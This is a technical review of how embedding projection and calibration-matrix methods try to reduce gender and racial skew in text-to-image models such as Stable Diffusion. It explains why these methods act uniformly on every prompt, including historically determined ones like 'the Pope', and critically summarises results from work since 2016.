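# Debiasing image generators by embedding projection and sampling guidance: why the methods act on every prompt, and what happens to historical prompts

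## How a text-to-image model uses a prompt, and where demographic skew enters

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Bias researchers have mostly studied Stable Diffusion, an openly released family of these models. When a prompt doesn't specify a person's demographic group, the models don't produce an even mix of groups. *LightFair* (2025), a study of bias in Stable Diffusion's text encoder, gives the ratio for "doctor" as nine men to one woman.

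Retraining a model on more balanced images is expensive, so some researchers have looked for corrections that leave the trained image network unchanged. Embedding projection removes a gender or race direction from the numerical form of the prompt. Sampling guidance pushes each image toward a chosen group while the model is generating it. Most of these methods treat "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "the Pope" the same way, though only "a doctor" leaves the person's gender open. They do so because of how the model processes the words in a prompt.

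### From the prompt to the picture

A text encoder first turns a prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse", into numbers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned web images so that matching captions and images are close together in a shared space. The software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to 77 tokens, and the encoder returns 768 numbers for each. This array, called the text embedding, is all the image network receives of the prompt. The numbers for a token depend on the tokens before it, so "nurse" gets different numbers in "a male nurse" than in "a nurse".

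The picture itself begins as random noise. In training, developers mix a real image x₀ with random noise ε in proportions that depend on a step number t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. A network called the noise predictor learns to estimate ε from the noisy mixture. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), a study of sampler settings, describes how the number of steps fell from 1,000 to as few as 20. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, a 64 by 64 grid for a picture 512 pixels square, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

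The network uses the embedding at every step, through layers called cross-attention. For each position in the grid, it computes a query, which is a short list of numbers, and for each token of the prompt it computes a key and a value. The layer's output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The layer compares each position's query with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A position where a face is forming can give "nurse" a large weight, and the output there then includes any gender information in the value for "nurse".

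Gender becomes visible only after generation is under way. *LightFair* filtered partly generated images of male and female doctors and found the two almost indistinguishable when 70% of the noise schedule remained; hair and facial features came later. Once those features have formed, they are hard to reverse, so a method that acts during generation has limited time to correct them.

Newer models follow largely the same steps but use different components. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), for instance, works on FLUX.1-dev, which replaces the older U-Net noise predictor with a diffusion transformer. FLUX.1-dev also uses two text encoders, CLIP for a single summary vector and T5 for finer linguistic structure.

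One more ingredient matters, because the steering methods build on it. A noise predictor left to itself follows the prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed running the predictor twice at each step and combining the results:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅)

In this formula, z is the current noisy grid and c is the conditioning information (a class label in the paper's experiments, the text embedding in Stable Diffusion). ε(z, c) is the noise estimate with the prompt, and ε(z, ∅) is the estimate with an empty placeholder. w sets the guidance strength, and ε̃ is the estimate the sampler uses. The same network can supply both estimates because developers randomly replace c with the placeholder during training.

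The formula can be rearranged as ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)], with s = 1 + w. The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to the estimate, and s, which most software calls the guidance scale, multiplies that change. *LightFair* uses Stable Diffusion's default scale of 7.5. At that scale, if the prompt changes a number in the estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Ho and Salimans present the method as trading diversity for quality, and Roos and colleagues found that a higher scale goes with a stronger skew toward the majority group. Sampling guidance for debiasing adds another term of the same kind, whose direction comes from a word such as "woman".

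### Where the skew comes from

The training images are already demographically skewed. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled some 200 million human figures in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. Their classifier labelled about 42% of the figures as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times as many as Black, the next largest group, and more than half as having no usable cue to race.

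For more than two thousand words for social roles and traits, they then compared the share of women in images whose captions contain the word with the share in images that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated for it. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. For CLIP, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on the images used to probe it. The captions therefore predict much of the difference in how male or female the words lean. This does not mean that balanced captions would remove the same fraction of the skew. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred alongside people who are not White.

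*LightFair* looks one stage further along, at the text encoder. In CLIP's shared space the embedding of "CEO" lies nearer to the average of images of men, and that of "nurse" nearer to the average of images of women. For 80 occupations the study measured how unequal these two distances were:

D = | s(text, average male image) − s(text, average female image) |

where s is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings. It then generated 500 images per occupation. The larger D was, the more lopsided the images came out.

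In a second experiment, *LightFair* measured bias before and after the noise predictor for six occupations. For "doctor", it first measured how much closer the text embedding lies to one of "male doctor" and "female doctor" than to the other, then made the same comparison using averaged embeddings of the generated images. The difference was larger for the images, and *LightFair* concludes that the encoder introduces bias and the noise predictor amplifies it. It also reports that the noise predictor shows very little bias when the prompt states the attribute.

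The claim about the encoder seems solid enough, but the claim about amplification is less well supported. It rests on only six occupations, and distances between texts may not have the same spread as distances between images, so the two numbers may not be on the same scale. The image-side figure is also close to circular, because if nine in ten generated doctors are men, the average generated doctor will almost automatically be near the average male doctor.

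Other measurements are more mixed. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, compared Stable Diffusion's output with 1.8 million training images for about 150 occupations. The gender skew was stronger in the generated images for 56% of the occupations, about the same for 22% and weaker for 22%. They could not easily attribute the difference to one component, because CLIP was trained on different data. Roos and colleagues warn that "amplification" presupposes a baseline. They cite earlier work by Seshadri and co-authors, who traced much of the apparent amplification to a mismatch between detailed training captions and the bare prompts used in tests. Some amplification remained after that correction. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, adds the image compressor as another possible source, on the grounds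 that it best preserves the features that dominate the training data.

Correcting the embedding therefore addresses only part of the demographic skew, though it may still be enough to change the images considerably.

### Measuring parity

Parity means that images generated from a prompt show each group equally often. For a prompt p and any two groups a and b, it requires P(a | p) = P(b | p), where P(a | p) is the probability that an image generated from p shows a member of group a. Friedrich and colleagues call this statistical parity. *LightFair* calls it equalized odds, a term that elsewhere in fairness research refers to equal error rates.

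Parity is a property of a set of images, so researchers generate a batch from one prompt with different starting noise, run a classifier on the images, and count the results. Some use a classifier trained on FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced across seven race groups. Others use CLIP to check whether each image is closer to "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman". Roos and colleagues ask LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether the person is male.

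*LightFair* condenses the shares into a score it calls Bias-O, the average absolute difference in share over all pairs of groups. Nine men to one woman gives |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. Across six occupations, with 100 images per prompt, the unmodified models scored as follows:

| Model | Gender (2 groups) | Race (3 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

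The highest possible race score is 0.67, because a model that only ever drew one of the three groups would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3. A score of 0.63 is therefore close to the worst possible value. With 100 images per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would still average about 0.08 on gender, because random batches seldom split exactly in half.

The labels are a bigger worry. They record how a person looks to a classifier rather than the person's identity, and nearly all of this work sorts people into two genders. Girrbach and colleagues, who used seven categories of race and ethnicity, had two people label 648 images to check their classifier. The two people agreed on race with a Cohen's kappa of 0.654 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the classifier agreed with them about as well, averaging 0.638. The people disagreed a fair amount, particularly over White, Latino and Middle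 Eastern faces. The classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the body was mostly hidden.

Coarser racial categories make images easier to label but the results less informative. *LightFair* counts White, Black and Asian. *Embedding Arithmetic* counts White, Black, Asian and Indian, chosen partly because its classifier recognizes those groups reliably. A model could score perfectly on either list while producing hardly any Latino or Middle Eastern people. When CLIP labels the images, the measurement also relies on a network that has the skew under study. *LightFair* acknowledges that its metrics may be biased, so it uses several.

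### Which prompts, and which decisions

*LightFair* describes a prompt as having two slots, one for an attribute ("female") and one for a main word ("doctor"), and requires parity whenever the attribute slot is empty. This works for "doctor", but the attribute slot of "the Pope" is also empty, so the definition, taken literally, would require half of all generated popes to be women. An empty slot can mean either that the attribute is open or that the main word already implies it, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of prompt.

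A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor" or "a photo of a nurse", neither states nor implies the person's gender or race. An even mix is at least a reasonable target here, though someone might prefer the real proportions in the profession. An attribute-specific prompt, such as "a photo of a male doctor" or "a portrait of a female firefighter", states the attribute, and every image should show it. A historically determined prompt, such as "the King of France" or "the Pope", states no attribute, but the facts about its subject determine one. An even mix is an error for such a prompt, at least if the user wanted a factually accurate picture.

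The classification applies to each attribute separately, since "a male doctor" specifies gender but leaves race open. Some prompts are also borderline. "A United States senator in 1950" nearly determines gender, but one of the 96 senators that year, Margaret Chase Smith, was a woman, so neither an even split nor an all-male set of images would be quite right.

A uniform intervention applies the same rule to every prompt, without checking whether the prompt needs it. The rule can involve chance. For example, a method that picks "man" or "woman" at random for each image and steers toward that choice is still uniform if it does so even when the prompt is for an image of the Pope.

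Any intervention, uniform or not, involves deciding whether to act on a prompt, how strongly to act, and which distribution to aim for. The system of Friedrich and colleagues handles each decision separately. A lookup table identifies the prompts that need correcting, a scale sets how strong the correction is, and a probability distribution determines which group each image is steered toward. *LightFair* shows that the target can be changed independently. Starting from a ratio of nine male doctors to one female, it set targets of 7:3 and 3:7 as well as an even split.

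Any of the three decisions could in principle protect a historically determined prompt such as "the Pope". A gate, a test that runs before or during generation, could exempt the prompt from the intervention, the strength could be set to zero for it, or its target distribution could be all men. Each option requires information about the prompt, which a uniform intervention doesn't use. A strength high enough to balance gender in images of doctors therefore also applies to images of popes.

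## Removing a gender direction from word embeddings, 2016 to 2022

Embedding projection is older than text-to-image models. Researchers first used it on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, or list of numbers. A program learns the vectors from a large body of text, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Unlike CLIP's text encoder, a word embedding gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

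Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding that a program called word2vec had learned from Google News articles. Arithmetic on its vectors solves analogies. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

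Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to remove the association between "woman" and "homemaker" but keep the one between "woman" and "queen". Their method used a projection to delete the gender component of every word's vector, except for words on an exempt list. Later researchers mostly used the projection without the list.

### Finding and deleting the gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction that points roughly from male to female. A single pair is unreliable because words can have other meanings (a crew can "man the station"), so Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man and daughter/son. They applied principal component analysis to the ten differences to find the directions along which these varied most. One direction explained far more of the variation than any other, and they took it as the gender direction g,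 with length 1.

They also scaled every word vector w to length 1. The dot product w·g then measures how far the word leans toward one gender. A step called "neutralize" subtracts that component and rescales the result:

w_new = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The real vectors have 300 numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Let the gender direction be g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points toward the female side, and let the vector for "nurse" be (0.6, 0, 0.8).

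1. The dot product is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.36.
2. The gender component is 0.36 × g = (0.216, 0.288, 0).
3. Subtracting it from "nurse" leaves (0.384, −0.288, 0.8).
4. This vector has length 0.933, and dividing by that gives (0.412, −0.309, 0.857).

The dot product of the new vector with g is zero, so "nurse" no longer leans either way.

The subtraction is the same as multiplying w by the orthogonal projection matrix P = I − ggᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ removes several directions at once, where the columns of A are the directions to remove.

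P depends only on the directions, so it does the same thing to every vector. Suppose "queen" is (0.3, 0.4, 0.866) and "king" is (−0.3, −0.4, 0.866), which differ only in gender. The projection turns both into (0, 0, 0.866), so the two words become indistinguishable. Real word pairs differ in other ways too, but they would still lose much of what separates them.

A further step, "equalize", adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". In the original embedding, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother", partly because the pair also differs outside the gender direction. The step replaces the non-gender parts of the two vectors with their average, then gives the vectors gender components of equal size and opposite sign. If the shared part has length 0.8, the gender components are +0.6 and −0.6, which keeps both vectors at length 1. Every neutralized word is then equally far from both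 words in the pair. The step also erases legitimate differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb meaning to exempt someone from a new rule.

To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies for she/he and had ten US crowd workers rate each one. The share that at least half the workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6% after debiasing. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

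### The exempt words

Since "queen" means a female ruler, its gender component is part of its meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore neutralized only words they considered gender-neutral. To find the gender-specific words, they searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female", "man" and "wife", and went through the several hundred results by hand. This left 218 of the 26,377 words in their working vocabulary, among them "king", "queen", "grandmother", "monk", "nun" and "congressman".

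The full embedding has three million entries, too many to check by hand. A linear classifier trained on the 218 words labeled the rest, expanding the list to 6,449. In cross-validation the classifier had an F-score of 0.627, where 1 would mean no false entries and no omissions, so the longer list probably contains many mistakes.

The hand-made list also involved judgment calls. When in doubt, Bolukbasi and colleagues treated a word as neutral, and they left out clothing because people of any gender may wear it. They acknowledge "beard", "estrogen" and "rabbi" as exceptions, but only "beard" and "estrogen" are on the list.

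"Pope" is not among the 218 words either, so unless the classifier happened to add it, the method would neutralize it along with "doctor". Even this early and fairly careful exemption was designed for words that are gendered by definition, not by historical fact, although it covers some of the latter, such as "king".

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose to include an exemption. They mention that in 2015 Schmidt had independently proposed removing several gender dimensions from an entire embedding.

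### What the projection leaves behind

The next major criticism came from Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the projection removed too little and mostly hid gender bias. Excluding inherently gendered words, they took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly toward each gender before debiasing. They then used a clustering algorithm, given no gender labels, to sort the debiased vectors into two groups. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing and about 50% for random grouping.

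In another experiment, they trained a nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, on 1,000 debiased words. It predicted the original leaning of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3% before debiasing.

This happens because the projection barely changes the distances between most words. After debiasing, "nurse" is as close to "he" as to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg expect this to matter in practice, because a program that screens résumés could still learn to favour one cluster of words. Their experiments show that the information is available to such a program, but not that any particular program uses it. The experiments also left out the inherently gendered words, so they don't measure how well the exemption worked.

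Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with a method called iterative null-space projection. It learns which directions to remove:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, such as gender, from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's null space, which removes every component the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common group.

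The result is still a single projection matrix. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, another word embedding, using 7,500 each of male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is chance. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%. A score for how well two clusters match the gender groups fell from 100% to 0.31%.

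That largely answers the clustering objection, but not the broader one. A small neural network still recovered gender from the projected vectors with 85.0% accuracy. For professions, the correlation between a word's original leaning and the leaning of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Yet the kind of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so the failure of one classifier is weak evidence that the information is gone.

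The algorithm also exempts no words. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words by their position along the he/she direction, and these labels do not distinguish words that are female by definition from words that are female by stereotype.

### What linear removal guarantees

Ravfogel and colleagues call a set of vectors "linearly guarded" if no linear classifier can predict the attribute more accurately than by always guessing the most common group. They warn that their method does not protect against nonlinear classifiers.

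The limit of linear removal is easier to see in a later method, *LEACE* (2023), which computes in one step the smallest linear correction that removes all covariance between the vectors and the attribute. For two groups, this makes their average vectors identical. But the groups can still differ. If half the male-leaning words are at −1 on one coordinate and half at +1, while all the female-leaning words are at 0, both averages are 0 and LEACE has nothing to remove there, yet squaring the coordinate separates the groups perfectly.

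The noise predictor in a diffusion model is a nonlinear network, so a guarantee that covers only linear classifiers does not prevent it from using gender information in the prompt. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still lists recovery by nonlinear classifiers as a weakness of both null-space projection and LEACE.

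The guarantee also applies to a dataset as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses. They reduced this problem by training each round's classifier on a single randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) treats unpredictability across the whole dataset and unpredictability within each class as separate requirements.

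Removing more directions isn't always better. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection based on the two groups' averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection and changed the rest of the embedding less, though the 35 rounds scored better on one standard test of stereotyped associations. Projection can even introduce information about the attribute. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) reports that the original groups can often be reconstructed from projected data, even when the data contained no such information beforehand.

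All these guarantees concern whether a classifier can recover the attribute. They don't cover whether a particular input should lose it, which the exemption list was meant to decide.

### The exemption in sentences and image search

Someone can try to list all the gendered words in a vocabulary, but not all the gendered sentences, because the number of possible sentences is unlimited. Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) faced this problem in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* when they adapted the 2016 method to BERT and ELMo, two networks that compute vectors from whole sentences.

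"Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" (2020) took sentences from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, Reddit, a television comedy and spoken video reviews, and swapped gendered words to create pairs that differed only in gender. It encoded these sentences as vectors and used principal component analysis to find one or more bias directions. It then subtracted the projection onto these directions from each new sentence vector.

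Liang and colleagues knew this was too broad. They write that gender should not be removed from "grandmother" or from the sentence "she gave birth to me". But they found it extremely hard to identify neutral sentences, so in their downstream tests they removed the component from every sentence. They also skipped the equalize step because they could not list all the sentence pairs it would need.

On six tests of gender association, the average effect size in BERT fell from 0.354 to 0.256. This average includes some overcorrection. On a test pairing male and female terms with career and family, the effect went from 0.108 to −0.437, so the association reversed and became four times as large. BERT's score for classifying film reviews by sentiment fell from 92.7 to 89.1, and its score for judging grammaticality fell from 57.6 to 55.4. Liang and colleagues warn that treating every sentence alike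 could hurt performance on data with many gendered sentences. Their scores combine neutral and gendered sentences, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the gendered ones.

Two methods for image search, which ranks existing pictures by how well they match a written query, treat the exemption differently. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) expect an even mix of men and women only for gender-neutral queries.

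The FairSample training method treats gender-neutral and gender-specific queries differently. Image-search models learn partly from pictures that don't match the query. FairSample draws these equally from images of men and images of women when the query is neutral, and keeps the ordinary sampling when it is gender-specific.

Their other method, CLIP-clip, has no such exemption. It takes a trained CLIP model and deletes from its embeddings the 100 numbers, out of about 500, that carry the most information about gender. Deleting coordinates is also an orthogonal projection, one that removes whole axes. CLIP-clip does this to every image and every query, so "a man with a red helmet" loses the same 100 numbers as "a person with a red helmet".

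The evaluation could not show what that does to gendered queries, because Wang and colleagues rewrote them all as neutral ones before testing. For example, "a man with a red helmet" became "a person with a red helmet". On one test set, the gender imbalance in the top ten results fell from 0.265 to 0.206, which means that among images showing only men or only women, the share showing men fell from roughly 63% to 60%. The correct image appeared in the top ten for 86.0% of queries, down from 88.0%.

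Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision*, criticized the imbalance measure because it averages signed values, so a query that returns mostly women can cancel out one that returns mostly men. They also found that CLIP-clip reduces accuracy on several tasks unrelated to gender.

By 2022, researchers had applied the projection, without the exemption list, to the family of text encoders that Stable Diffusion uses. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) applied it to image generation in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. They added a softer operator called a calibration matrix and sought a single matrix "universally applicable to every prompt".

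## One correction matrix for every prompt, 2023

Chuang and colleagues, of MIT and Google Research, published two versions of their method in 2023. The February version corrected Stable Diffusion 1.4 using feedback from the model's generated images. The May revision computed one matrix from pairs of prompts and applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both versions used the calibration matrix, which the team first developed for image classification.

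### Where the plain projection failed

CLIP can sort photographs by hair colour by checking whether each one is closer to a prompt for dark hair or one for blond hair. These prompts also carry gender information. The blond-hair prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to "female" and 0.77 to "male" in CLIP's embedding space. Chuang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and reported the lowest.

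Chuang and colleagues first tried P₀, their name for the orthogonal projection used in the work on word embeddings. With one CLIP model, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 61.4%. In an image search test with a larger CLIP model, it raised the gender skew of the top 1,000 results from 0.206 to 0.349, which means the more common gender's share of the results rose from roughly 61% to 71%. They suggest that a few prompts give only a rough estimate of the direction to remove.

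The choice of directions may matter as much. Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a direction computed from differences, such as "she" minus "he". Chuang and colleagues build P₀ from the embeddings of whole prompts, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman". The space those embeddings span includes what the prompts have in common, so the projection removes that too. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* that projecting out "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" also removes much of "doctor".

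### Positive pairs and the calibration loss

A positive pair consists of two prompts that should mean the same thing once the unwanted attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Chuang and colleagues look for a matrix P that makes the two embeddings in each pair similar while staying close to P₀. They minimize the calibration loss:

‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) · Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

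The sum runs over all pairs (i, j) in the set S, |S| is the number of pairs, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings in a pair. The first term penalizes any departure from P₀. The second term, weighted by λ, penalizes any difference that remains after the correction between paired prompts such as "male doctor" and "female doctor".

No training is necessary, because the loss has an exact minimum. Let Z be the matrix whose columns are the differences zᵢ − zⱼ, and write λ′ for λ/|S|. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives P(I + λ′ZZᵀ) = P₀, and so

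P* = P₀(I + λ′ZZᵀ)⁻¹

The factor on the right, C = (I + λ′ZZᵀ)⁻¹, is the calibration matrix.

Adding C to the projection raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 82.2%, compared with 75.9% for the uncorrected model. In the Waterbirds test, the background of a picture misleads the classifier about the kind of bird. Worst-group accuracy on that test was 39.6% without correction, 48.1% with the projection alone and 74.0% with the projection and C.

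These gains depended on pairs that named the classes. When Chuang and colleagues removed the hair colour from the CelebA pairs, leaving only the attribute, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 52.8%. A matrix computed from pairs about one subject may therefore work less well on another, which is a concern if the matrix is meant for all prompts.

### How the matrix shrinks a direction

A singular value decomposition of Z shows what C does. It finds perpendicular directions along which the pairs differ, and gives each a singular value s that is large when the pairs differ a lot along it. C multiplies the part of an embedding along such a direction by

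1 / (1 + λ′s²)

If s is zero, the factor is 1 and C changes nothing. If λ′s² is 3, the factor is 1/4. As λ′s² grows, the factor approaches zero and C becomes more like a projection.

Suppose the pairs differ along a single gender direction, on which "a female doctor" is at +0.5, "a male doctor" at −0.5 and "a doctor" at −0.3. A factor of 1/4 moves them to +0.125, −0.125 and −0.075. This removes three quarters of the plain prompt's male lean, but also three quarters of the difference between the two prompts that state a gender. No choice of λ can correct "a doctor" without shrinking that difference, because all three prompts get the same factor. This follows from the loss, whose second term is smallest when "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" have the same embedding.

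Chuang and colleagues also derive C from a different problem, in which they adjust one prompt and leave the pairs where they are. Starting from the prompt's original embedding z₀, they look for the z that minimizes

‖z − z₀‖² + (λ/|S|) · Σ (zᵀzᵢ − zᵀzⱼ)²

The solution is z = Cz₀. The first term keeps the embedding of "a doctor" near its starting point, and the second pushes it toward being equally similar to the original embeddings of "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". This resembles the equalize step of 2016, except that here the prompt's embedding moves and the gendered pair stays fixed. This description fits a neutral prompt, but the software multiplies every prompt's embedding by C, including that of "a male doctor".

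### Balancing instead of deleting

For image generation, Chuang and colleagues drop P₀ and use only C, because they want to balance the gender information in the images, not eliminate it. Their classification results suggest that dropping P₀ reduces accuracy only slightly for gender. On CelebA, C alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.6%, against 82.2% with the projection. For the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the difference was much larger, with 55.6% for C alone against 74.0% with the projection.

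Whether C balances or deletes the gender direction depends on λ, which was 500 in the later image experiments. If every pair differs by the same vector of length ℓ, then λ′s² equals λℓ², regardless of the number of pairs. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 have ℓ² = 0.1, so C would multiply the gender component by 1/51, or about 0.02. The factor for Stable Diffusion's embeddings depends on their actual lengths, but at a setting like this C nearly deletes the direction. C may still be more practical than P₀ because it removes only the differences between prompts and keeps their shared content.

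However, Chuang and colleagues report in the February version that "a photo of a doctor" still gave a skewed set of images after calibration had made its embedding neutral. To get an even mix, they had to tilt the embedding slightly toward "female". They attribute this to the image network's own biases.

They therefore gave each group a weight wᵢ in the loss and adjusted the weights in rounds:

1. Compute the corrected embedding with the current weights and generate a batch of images.
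2. Use CLIP to estimate each group's share of the batch, rᵢ.
3. Add η(rᵢ − 1/k) to each weight, where k is the number of groups and η sets the step size.
4. Repeat, and keep the weights that gave the smallest gap between the largest and smallest shares.

A group with too many images gets a larger weight, which pushes the embedding away from that group. The procedure usually settled within 10 to 20 rounds.

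Chuang and colleagues first tuned the weights separately for five professions: athlete, doctor, nurse, scientist and teacher. According to human annotators, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.641 to 0.166, or from about 82:18 to 58:42. They then averaged the weights and applied the resulting single matrix to ten other professions. For these, the average gap fell from 0.675 to 0.452, or from about 84:16 to 73:27. The gap varied widely by profession, from below 0.1 for "manager" and "lawyer" to close to the maximum for "farmer" and "builder".

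The two sets of professions are different, so sharing a matrix may not explain all of the drop in performance. Still, the best results came from fitting a correction to each prompt, which takes a lot of computation because every new prompt needs its own rounds of image generation.

The shared matrix did worse on race. The gap between the largest and smallest racial groups fell from 0.641 to 0.477 by CLIP's labels but rose from 0.620 to 0.738 by human labels. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to errors in CLIP's race labels, which had guided the tuning. A method tuned and scored with the same classifier can thus appear to succeed even when people see more skew in the images than before.

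### Results on 100 professions

In the May revision, Chuang and colleagues wanted software to apply their universal matrix routinely between the text encoder and the image network. They presented this as an advantage over the lookup table of Friedrich and colleagues. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, list 100 job titles, then used 80 in the positive pairs for building the matrix and 20 for testing it. The pairs again named the class, as in "a photo of a male baker" and "a photo of a female baker". For race, the prompts named five groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino.

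For each profession they generated 100 images with the original model and 100 with the corrected one, using the same starting noise for both. They measured discrepancy as the distance between the observed shares and equal shares:

D = √( Σₐ (shareₐ − 1/k)² )

The sum runs over the k groups. With two groups, D is √2 times the distance of either share from one half, so it ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.707 when every image shows the same gender. With five groups the maximum is 0.894.

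On the 20 test professions, the average discrepancies were:

| Attribute and labels | Original model | With calibration matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, automatic labels | 0.412 | 0.354 |
| Gender, human labels | 0.472 | 0.372 |
| Race, automatic labels | 0.528 | 0.455 |
| Race, human labels | 0.723 | 0.589 |

All four figures improved, and race now improved under human labels too. But the corrected images are still far from parity. The larger gender's average share fell from 79% to 75% by the automatic labels and from 83% to 76% by the human labels. With 100 images per profession, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.06 on gender by chance. For race, a model would score a discrepancy of 0.589 if one group made up 73% of the images and the other four shared the rest equally. On the same assumption, the original model's 0.723 corresponds to 85%.

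It is unclear how many professions the human annotators labelled. The appendix gives a total of 1,500 images per model, which matches the 15 professions of the February version but not the 100 of the revision. Annotators could also mark an image as unidentifiable, and Chuang and colleagues left those images out of the calculation.

The correction had little effect on some prompts, such as "carpenter" and "builder", for which neither the original nor the corrected model produced women. One weakness of a shared matrix is that it applies the same factor to every profession, though some start with a much stronger skew than others. It also has no setting for the shares it should produce, because λ controls only how strongly it shrinks the gender direction. Shen, Du and colleagues criticize it and other early methods on this ground in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023).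 In their tests, the correction's effect varied with the image model and the wording of the prompt, and some combinations made the gender skew worse.

Later tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 found gains of a similar size. Lian and colleagues used BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, to label gender in images of 34 occupations. Average discrepancy fell from 0.479 to 0.415 with the calibrated method and to 0.396 with the hard projection, so the softer operator had no advantage on this measure. Their calibrated method has the same name as the one in the classification experiments, which includes P₀, so it may not be exactly the matrix that Chuang and colleagues used for images. For five highly skewed occupations, whose images three people labelled by hand, discrepancy fell much more, from 0.586 to 0.292.

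*SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also used human labels and found a smaller change, from 0.51 to 0.47. The formula it gives for the method is the one for the hard projection, so this result probably provides little evidence about the calibration matrix.

These are all early results on a model that newer ones have since replaced. A matrix computed for one text encoder doesn't carry over to another, so using the method on a newer model such as FLUX.1-dev would require computing and testing new matrices.

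The evidence for a universal matrix also covers a narrow range of prompts. Chuang and colleagues tried the February method on "a photo of a land bird", and it produced birds over water as well as over land. But their evaluation of people used only profession prompts, all in the form "a photo of a [profession]". Several test professions closely resemble training ones. The test set includes "web developer" and "civil engineer", for example, and the training set includes "software developer" and "engineer". The experiment shows that the correction extends to job titles outside the training set, but it didn't include prompts that state a gender or name a historical office.

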